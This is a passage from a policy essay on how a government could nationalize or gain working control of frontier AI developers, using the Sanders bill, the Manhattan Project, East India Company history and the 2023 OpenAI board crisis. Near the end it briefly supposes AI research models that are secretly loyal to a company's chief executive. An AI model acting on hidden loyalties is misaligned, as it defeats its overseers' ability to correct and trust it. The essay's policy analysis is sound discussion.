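Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and board seats, which Sanders wants the government to use to block decisions that could harm the public. With half the votes, the fund could defeat an ordinary shareholder resolution but would need an ally to pass one. The bill would thus combine the second stage with partial ownership, whereas a 5 percent stake would give the state income but very little power.

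A voluntary handover could take weeks. The Sanders bill would have to pass Congress and then survive a lawsuit over whether a tax payable in shares is a taking without compensation. A later government could reverse either measure by selling the shares.

#### What the critics say

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Ma quotes him as fearing that a government in control of AI could use it to rewrite history and conduct mass surveillance of Americans. This objection concerns control more than ownership, since it would apply equally to a government that directed a developer through contracts but hardly at all to one that only collected dividends.

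Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and would do so on political grounds. Thierer would use broad taxes to share the wealth and generally applicable rules to deal with the risks.

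This is a good argument against owning half of every leading developer, since the state would then profit from keeping out new competitors. It is less persuasive when the government wants control because a model is dangerous. Competition shows what customers will pay for, but customers would not suffer most of the harm if someone else used the model to attack a power grid. General rules might still handle that danger better than ownership, if they took effect in time.

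CEI bases its objection on Adam Smith's 1776 complaint that the East India Company treated its role as sovereign as "but an appendix to that of the merchant." Its main example of the harm is the 1773 rescue, when Parliament, along with granting the loan, exempted the Company's surplus tea exports to America from British duty. American merchants could not match the Company's prices, and their anger contributed to the Boston Tea Party. CEI expects a government that owns shares in a company to favor it similarly, through procurement, export licenses or lenient antitrust enforcement.

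The British case only partly fits this argument. Britain did not own the East India Company's shares, and Parliament dealt with the conflict Smith described by increasing state control and, in 1833, ending the Company's trade. But CEI is right that a financial interest can weaken supervision. While ministers expected £400,000 a year from the Company, they left its government of Bengal alone. A Treasury that counted on dividends from AI developers might be just as reluctant to stop a profitable release.

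#### A rescue of AI developers

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue for nationalizing developers that fail. They doubt that selling frontier models can stay profitable. A model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months. The best models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

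If investors give up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centers would become utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though the essay does not show that any of them has built a frontier model.

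If rivals give away models almost as good, the government has less reason to rescue a failing developer. The public would lose little when the developer closed, and the government could use the free models or hire some of the staff. The stronger argument for a rescue is that a bankruptcy court might sell the weights of a dangerous model to the highest bidder. But that would justify taking custody of the weights, which would cost far less than running the whole business.

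When Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, stock in the chipmaker Nvidia was slumping, and SpaceX's had dropped sharply within weeks of going public. AI shares fell again in the autumn. When share prices fall, the government can buy a stake for less, and developers that lose money must pay more for new capital. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

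This makes a rescue more likely, but a fall in share prices doesn't by itself leave a developer unable to pay its bills. AIG needed cash immediately, whereas a developer can postpone a training run or sell part of itself to a richer technology company. Anthropic's revenue was also still growing quickly in the summer. A market crash is a poor substitute for a law because a rescue gives the state power over whichever company is weakest, while the company that most worries a government is likely to be the strongest.

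### A government project

In a government project, the state owns the technology from the start and hires companies to build it. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about such weapons. The Army set up the project in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran major plants, but the government owned what they made.

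Few elected officials could have stopped the Manhattan Project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and they knew little. Even Vice President Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died.

Congress gave the project a permanent legal basis with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. A dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge took up much of that time. The act gave control to a civilian commission, made the government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb), and kept nearly all information about atomic weapons secret by default. Congress allowed private nuclear reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel only in 1964.

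This was the most complete state control in any of these cases, but the government had the technology from the start. With AI, private companies have the models, the staff and most of the computing power. A government project would have to take over these companies, hire them, or catch up with them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to be alarmed by the speed of progress and by Chinese spying, and thought that no start-up could safely handle superintelligence. The project would not require outright nationalization, because developers and cloud companies might agree, under pressure, to merge their work under government direction, much as arms manufacturers work for the Pentagon. By late 2026, with more than a year left in the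 forecast period, the government had closer ties to the developers, but they still trained their models separately and for themselves.

Money would be a serious obstacle to a project that started from nothing. At its recent pace of nearly $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic alone would spend more on computing in a year than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A merger would avoid duplicating some of this spending, but Congress would still have to pay for the training runs or let private investors share in the project.

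#### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom argues for keeping AGI development in companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. The host government would regulate these companies and could stop an unsafe product or shut down development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalize them. In effect, it would stop at the second stage, with limited powers to set safety and security requirements.

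One of Bostrom's arguments concerns fairness. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8 percent from ownership and influence. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the population owns everything in equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is

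G = 1 − p

If Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's population, held equal stakes in an American project and foreigners held none, the Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so. The comparison depends on counting foreigners' stake in the project as zero, though a government could share the benefits by treaty, and a company's shareholders could vote to keep them.

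Bostrom's argument about power is more important here. A company and a government that can block each other may be safer than a secret project under one president, especially if AGI could take over much of the work of soldiers, police and analysts. Open investment would also not require a huge public budget, and could begin immediately because the legal forms already exist. It would give rival countries a share in the result and perhaps less reason to race.

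The safeguards against confiscation would also obstruct a justified takeover. Bostrom suggests placing data centers in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that could jointly switch off the American ones. In an emergency, these measures would protect a reckless company as well as a responsible one. He also concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and proposes an "unusually close coupling" of company and government, possibly with officials inside the company. That could in effect become the third stage.

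Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shares the worry about a single government but tentatively favors a coalition of democracies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. The coalition would hire one or more existing developers and ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought expects a lower risk of dictatorship than under an American project, but more bureaucracy. It also expects more time to deal with dangers than if regulated companies developed AGI, but a greater concentration of power.

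A sudden leap in capability or a Chinese breakthrough would be the most likely trigger for any of these projects. If developers agreed to merge, a project might start within months. Congress could end it by withholding funding, but only if enough members knew what the money was for.

### How long the precedents took

The table gives the time to act and how long the state kept the control it had gained.

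| Case | Path | What prompted it | Time to act | Stage reached | How long control lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Seizure under a statute | US entry into the war | Almost 9 months | Third | 26 months | Return planned by Congress |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Seizure without a statute | Strike notice | 4 days | Third | 55 days | Supreme Court |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Order under a statute | No single event | – | Second | 50 days | Chinese export ban |
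| AIG, 2008 | Rescue | Credit downgrade | 1 day | Third and fourth | 4 years and 3 months | Sale of the shares |
| Intel, 2025 | Shares | Trump's call for the chief executive to resign | 15 days | Fourth, in part | Continuing in 2026 | – |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Government project | Einstein's letter | 3 years | Third and fourth | 4 years and 4 months | Transfer to a civilian commission |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Government monopoly by statute | Hiroshima | 12 months | Fourth, for fissionable material | 18 years | Congress allowed private ownership |

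The Defense Production Act is missing because no president has used it to force changes in an AI product.

Control gained quickly could still last. The government took control of AIG in a day and kept it for years, because the company had agreed and had no better offer. The steel seizure was short-lived because it had neither consent nor a statute behind it. Nexperia shows that a statute is not always enough, since another country could make the order too damaging to maintain.

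New legislation was slow compared with the pace of AI progress. By METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 130.8 days. At that rate, it would double almost three times in the year between Hiroshima and the Atomic Energy Act, and about eight times in the 35 months between the Army's takeover of the bomb project and the first test.

### An invented case

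Suppose an American developer announces a model that can break into almost any computer network without human help. The developer plans to use it internally and sell it to a few customers. The president decides that no private company should have it. The developer has plenty of money and refuses to give the model up. Two rivals are four months behind.

The government could use export controls to stop foreign access to a model within hours, and in practice perhaps all sales, as it did in June 2026. But the developer's American staff could keep using the model, including to build a better one.

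Within days, the president could use the Defense Production Act to demand the model for the military. The developer would keep its own access. He might then try to allocate the entire supply to the government, which would exclude private customers. But the Act lets him control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the developer could argue that only the computing power to run it is scarce. The developer would comply under protest and ask a judge for a restraining order.

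The president could also send officials to seize the data centers. If no statute authorized the seizure, the developer would sue. In the steel case, the first ruling came after three weeks and the last after eight. Returning the mills could restore roughly what their owners had before, but restoring a developer's position would be much harder once officials had copied its model. Even an illegal seizure could therefore give the government what it wanted. The company might still have the model too, because employees could have made copies.

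Buying shares would do little to give the government control. A 5 percent stake would not change who had access to the model, and the developer does not need rescuing. Congress could force the sale of a controlling stake, but if it is going to pass a law, it might as well legislate on the model itself.

An act like that of 1946 could ban private possession of all models above a certain level of capability and compensate their owners. Unlike the measures aimed at a single company, it would also cover the two rivals. If Congress took a year, the rivals would probably have matched the model about eight months before the law passed. If Congress moved as fast as Parliament did with the Regulating Act in 1773, the law could be in force after 34 days, before either rival had matched the model. Lawmakers would then have about a month to decide what level of capability to ban and how to value property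 that no one had ever sold.

The developer and the government would both have reason to bargain in the meantime, the developer to avoid criminal penalties and a long shutdown, and the president to avoid losing in court. Within weeks, they might agree on joint custody of the weights, with officials controlling who could use them and the developer keeping ownership. This would probably be the fastest way for the government to gain power over the developer's internal use of the weights, and it would not require a seizure. But the developer could demand concessions in return, and the agreement would not bind its rivals.

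Congress could strengthen the government's position by passing a law, before any such model existed, that defined the danger, limited how long emergency control could last and set out how to calculate compensation. But every later president would then have a power to seize companies that Truman lacked in 1952, and some might use it against a developer for political reasons.

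## From legal control to working control

A government can gain the legal right to make a company's decisions and still lack working control, which is the ability to run the company and maintain its output. The Dutch and British states gained most of this control with little effort because most of the companies' employees kept doing the same jobs for a new employer. An AI developer's most valuable employees could leave within weeks, and the models they left behind would soon be out of date.

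How much working control a government needs depends on its aim. To keep a dangerous model out of use, officials only have to switch it off and secure the copies. To use the model themselves, they need its weights, enough computers to run it and some engineers. To build the next model, they need nearly everything the developer has.

| What the state would need | Who has it | Could a legal order secure it? |
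|---|---|---|
| Trained models | The developer | Yes, but rivals would soon have better ones |
| Computing power | The developer and its cloud providers | Yes, for existing data centers |
| Cooperation of cloud providers | A few very large companies | Mostly, since they cannot move their buildings |
| Research staff and their unwritten knowledge | The staff themselves | No, they can resign or do less |
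| Income | Customers and investors | No, though public money could replace it |

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so a government that took over either company would take on its rental contracts along with its models. Anthropic's bills would be about $40 billion a year at its recent pace. If officials kept the company's models for government use only, they would still owe that money but lose the revenue from sales. Continuing to sell would help only briefly without new models, because each model soon loses its value, as Schneier and Sanders note.

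### Who stayed in 1796 and 1858

The Dutch state replaced the VOC's directors in March 1796, but the governor-general in Batavia, Willem Arnold Alting, kept his post for almost another year. His successor, Pieter Gerardus van Overstraten, had worked for the company in Asia since 1781. He took over in February 1797, and the authorities in the Netherlands did not confirm him until January 1798. Van Overstraten was the VOC's last governor-general and stayed in office after the company ceased to exist, governing for the state until he died in 1801. The new republic had a functioning administration from the start, although its officials resisted reform.

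Britain arranged the same continuity by statute. The *Government of India Act* of 1858 gave the new Secretary of State the Company's powers over all officers "appointed or continued" under the act. Administrators in India and much of the London staff kept their posts. The Secretary of State's new advisory council included men with experience of India, according to Banglapedia.

Officials in both countries had good reasons to stay. They kept their salaries and rank, and in Britain they had been carrying out ministers' orders for decades. They also had few other places to use what they knew. An official who had spent 20 years learning to assess land taxes in Bengal could not take that skill to a competitor.

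### The soldiers' protest of 1859

The Company's European soldiers were the main exception. On November 1, 1858, the governor-general, Lord Canning, read the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated the European troops present on becoming part of the royal forces. Brereton points out in *The White Mutiny* that this was premature, because a royal commission was still debating the terms of their transfer.

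The soldiers had enlisted with the Company, so they regarded the transfer as a new enlistment and wanted either the usual bounty or a discharge. The government's lawyers advised that the men had no enforceable claim, and the authorities refused both requests. In 1859 the protest spread through several stations, and men of one cavalry regiment would do only guard and barrack duties. Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State for India, told the House of Commons in July that the claim was "totally unfounded" and that the men had forgotten their oath, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

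The government eventually granted the discharge, with free passage home. 10,116 officers and men took it, and a government spokesman told the Commons in 1860 that half the local European army had left India. Those who stayed received credit for two years' extra service, according to Wood's answer in Hansard that August. Recruiters met the discharged men when they landed in Britain, but only 2,809 joined the British Army.

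In a minute that an opponent of the government read to the Commons, General Sir James Outram blamed the protest on the way officials had handled the transfer. According to Hansard, he did not think the men had a legal right to the choice. But Lord Palmerston had said before the transfer that they would of course be offered it, and the government then refused, citing only its lawyers' opinion that the men could not enforce the claim. In *White mutiny*, a history of the Bengal regiments, Stanley traces the protest partly to the men's ideas about their rights and their experience of civilian work. One officer at the time similarly described the newest recruits as coming from a class accustomed to strikes.

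The Spectator's *Postscript* put the loss from the dispute at 10,000 troops and more than £200,000. An earlier Spectator article, *The Road to Ruin*, complained that ministers had bungled a simple transfer and were now using the protest as an excuse to abolish the local European force. Ministers did abolish the force, and by 1861 its remaining infantry had become regiments of the British Army and its artillery and engineers had joined the royal corps. Officials were more careful this time, and the terms in The Gazette offered one group of soldiers a bounty for general service, a discharge, or a place in a local regiment on their existing conditions.

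Losing these men did not threaten British rule, because Britain had others like them. A government actuary estimated that 1,000 regular soldiers cost £10,000 a year more in India than 1,000 local ones, a difference of about 10 percent. The men who left did take some knowledge of the country with them, and a writer in one of Charles Dickens's magazines, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, called the local force "far less easy to create than to destroy."

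### How coercion could defeat itself

An AI developer may be much harder to restaff than a regiment. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, wrote *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He or she assumes that a determined government would get past any legal obstacle and asks what it would be left with. To illustrate the mechanisms rather than make a forecast, the essay follows an invented conflict with Anthropic to its end.

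The conflict begins when the government forces the company to supply an existing model on the government's terms. Within three months that model is no longer among the best, so officials ask for the latest one. They get it, but it refuses some tasks, such as work that might contribute to automated killing, because the company trained it to. Officials then demand a version without the refusals and, after a legal fight, the company has to make one.

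At this point the work slows down, though nobody goes on strike. People stop working late, write more formally and keep records to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual. Over the next month three or four senior researchers resign, probably starting with those who worked on the model's values. Their teams have to reorganize, and their successors must learn fragile systems that only the people who left really understood.

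Investors react next. The essay puts the leading developers' valuations at about 25 times revenue and their commitments to buy computing power at billions or tens of billions of dollars each. The companies made those commitments expecting to raise more money. Once investors believe the government might requisition the technology, they pay less for the shares, and the companies struggle to meet their commitments. The government offers guarantees because a failure would also hurt the cloud companies. In return it wants board seats, reports and more classified work, and the security clearances needed for that work divide the staff.

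By then the employees who had stayed for the money are leaving too, because their shares have lost value. Customers switch to competitors because the product is falling behind. The developer loses these customers' payments and the usage data that helps train its next model. When the government finally has control, the company is no longer among the leaders.

The R Street Institute also expects state control to slow AI down. It argues that reviews, licenses and other procedures would make discovery less likely even if every researcher stayed.

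"Twice as long" is only jhallard's guess for one project. If the same slowdown applied to all of a developer's research for a year, the company would make six months of progress and end the year six months behind its rivals. The leading developers were only a few months apart in 2026, so this would be enough to put it out of the lead.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on rivals that keep working at full speed and can hire whoever leaves. This was largely true of the industry in 2026. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers were already rich enough to give up their unvested shares. But hiring them may not help a rival much. Meta recruited leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, in jhallard's judgment, had still not rejoined the leaders by early 2026.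 The essay uses this to argue that a good team is more than a collection of talented people. For the same reason, losing a few researchers could badly damage a company without helping its rivals much.

It also assumes that the developer still depends on private investors. A government willing to pay for everything, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, could ignore the share price, but it would have to persuade Congress to cover the cost every year.

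The staff are hostile to a particular demand, to remove limits that many of them believe in. The Company's soldiers likewise objected to the terms of serving the Queen, not to the service itself. A takeover of an AI company after a serious accident or during a war might offend far fewer people, and some researchers who worry about the dangers of AI might even welcome it.

Finally, the government has to care about having the best model. According to the essay, although many military uses need reliability more than the latest abilities, a small advantage is likely to matter a lot in cyberwarfare. If officials took over a developer because its newest model was too dangerous, they might want it to slow down, provided that its rivals did too.

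### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Employees have already overturned a decision by the people who legally controlled a frontier developer. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had a deal to return and most of the board was leaving.

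The revolt strongly supports the claim that legal control of a developer can be worth little without its staff. It was far quicker than the gradual departures in jhallard's scenario. A government that appointed a new chief executive on a Friday could have faced the same letter on Monday.

The staff were in an unusually strong position, however. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology, so employees could expect to resume their work at Microsoft almost at once. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale. Loyalty and financial interest therefore both gave them reason to support Altman, but in a government takeover the two motives might conflict, especially if officials offered to honor the shares.

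Unlike OpenAI's board, a government could order Microsoft not to use the technology, cancel Microsoft's government contracts or guard the computers. It still could not make anyone do good research. The employees never had to carry out their threat to leave, so the revolt does not show how many would have gone or how well OpenAI would have worked without them.

### Taking over all the leading developers at once

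If the government took over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division together, a researcher who resigned could no longer do the same work for a leading American rival. A ban on frontier training outside the government's project would also prevent the researcher from doing it at a smaller company. The developers could not fall behind one another in the way jhallard describes, and customers in the United States would have fewer alternatives.

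Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could easily use existing export controls to stop the companies from moving abroad, and probably would. Individual researchers would be harder to keep. They could go abroad and take much of their knowledge with them, or they could retire. About 72 percent of the soldiers who took their discharge in 1859 and 1860 did not re-enlist, even though the army was the obvious employer for a trained soldier. The free passage home no doubt attracted some of them, but their departure suggests that people may leave an employer they resent even when no rival is waiting to hire them.

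A general takeover would also slow the whole American industry if it had the effects jhallard expects. The essay puts the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. If every American developer slowed to half speed and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would disappear in 14 months. Chinese developers might also slow down with fewer new American models to learn from, but a government that took over the industry to stay ahead of China could not count on that.

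The practical difficulties would also be greater. Google's AI researchers share chips and data centers with the rest of the company, which also rents computing power to Anthropic. Officials would have to separate the AI work from search, email and cloud services without interrupting any of them, while negotiating with thousands of employees at several companies.

### If models do the research

Near the end of the essay, jhallard questions the assumption that developers will keep depending on their researchers. All the leading developers are trying to automate their own work. They would probably automate support, operations and finance first, then software engineering. Nobody knows whether models can replace the researchers whose judgment matters most. The last 50 people might keep their bargaining power indefinitely, or their number might continue to shrink.

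As the staff shrinks, a few executives make more of the decisions, and governments know how to pressure executives. They can demand board seats, investigate a chief executive or have one replaced. In jhallard's comparison, a developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under government pressure, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research is much like an arms contractor. A government that waits might therefore get working control far more easily.

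Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026, which suggests that this change has started. But the company still needed its staff, because people still supervised the work and models were still weak at deciding what to investigate. jhallard expects senior researchers to resign first, and they may also be among the last people a model could replace.

If research were fully automated, a sudden seizure would be much more attractive. Officials who took the weights and the data centers would also get most of the workforce, because copies of the model would do the research and could not resign. In 1858 the British state had to persuade thousands of people to work for it.

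The models doing the research might still refuse to work on weapons or, in the case Cotra fears, be secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Officials would need specialists to examine and retrain them, and the people best able to do that would be the few employees the developer had left. Each of those employees would have more power to obstruct a takeover than any single researcher has today.

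Automated research would also need enormous computing power, so the owners of data centers would matter more. According to jhallard, a government could redirect existing capacity within weeks but would have to wait months or years for new chips. The government would therefore depend on a few cloud companies to keep the machines running. These companies are less able to resist than researchers are, because their wealth is in buildings and equipment they cannot move.

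Waiting is also risky, because the same automation that frees a developer from relying on its staff could speed up its research and help it pull away from its rivals and the state. The period when officials could seize a developer without ruining it, and the developer could not yet resist, could be short or might never come. To recognize that period, officials would have to know how much of the research the models were doing, and as of late 2026 the US government had no general right to that information.
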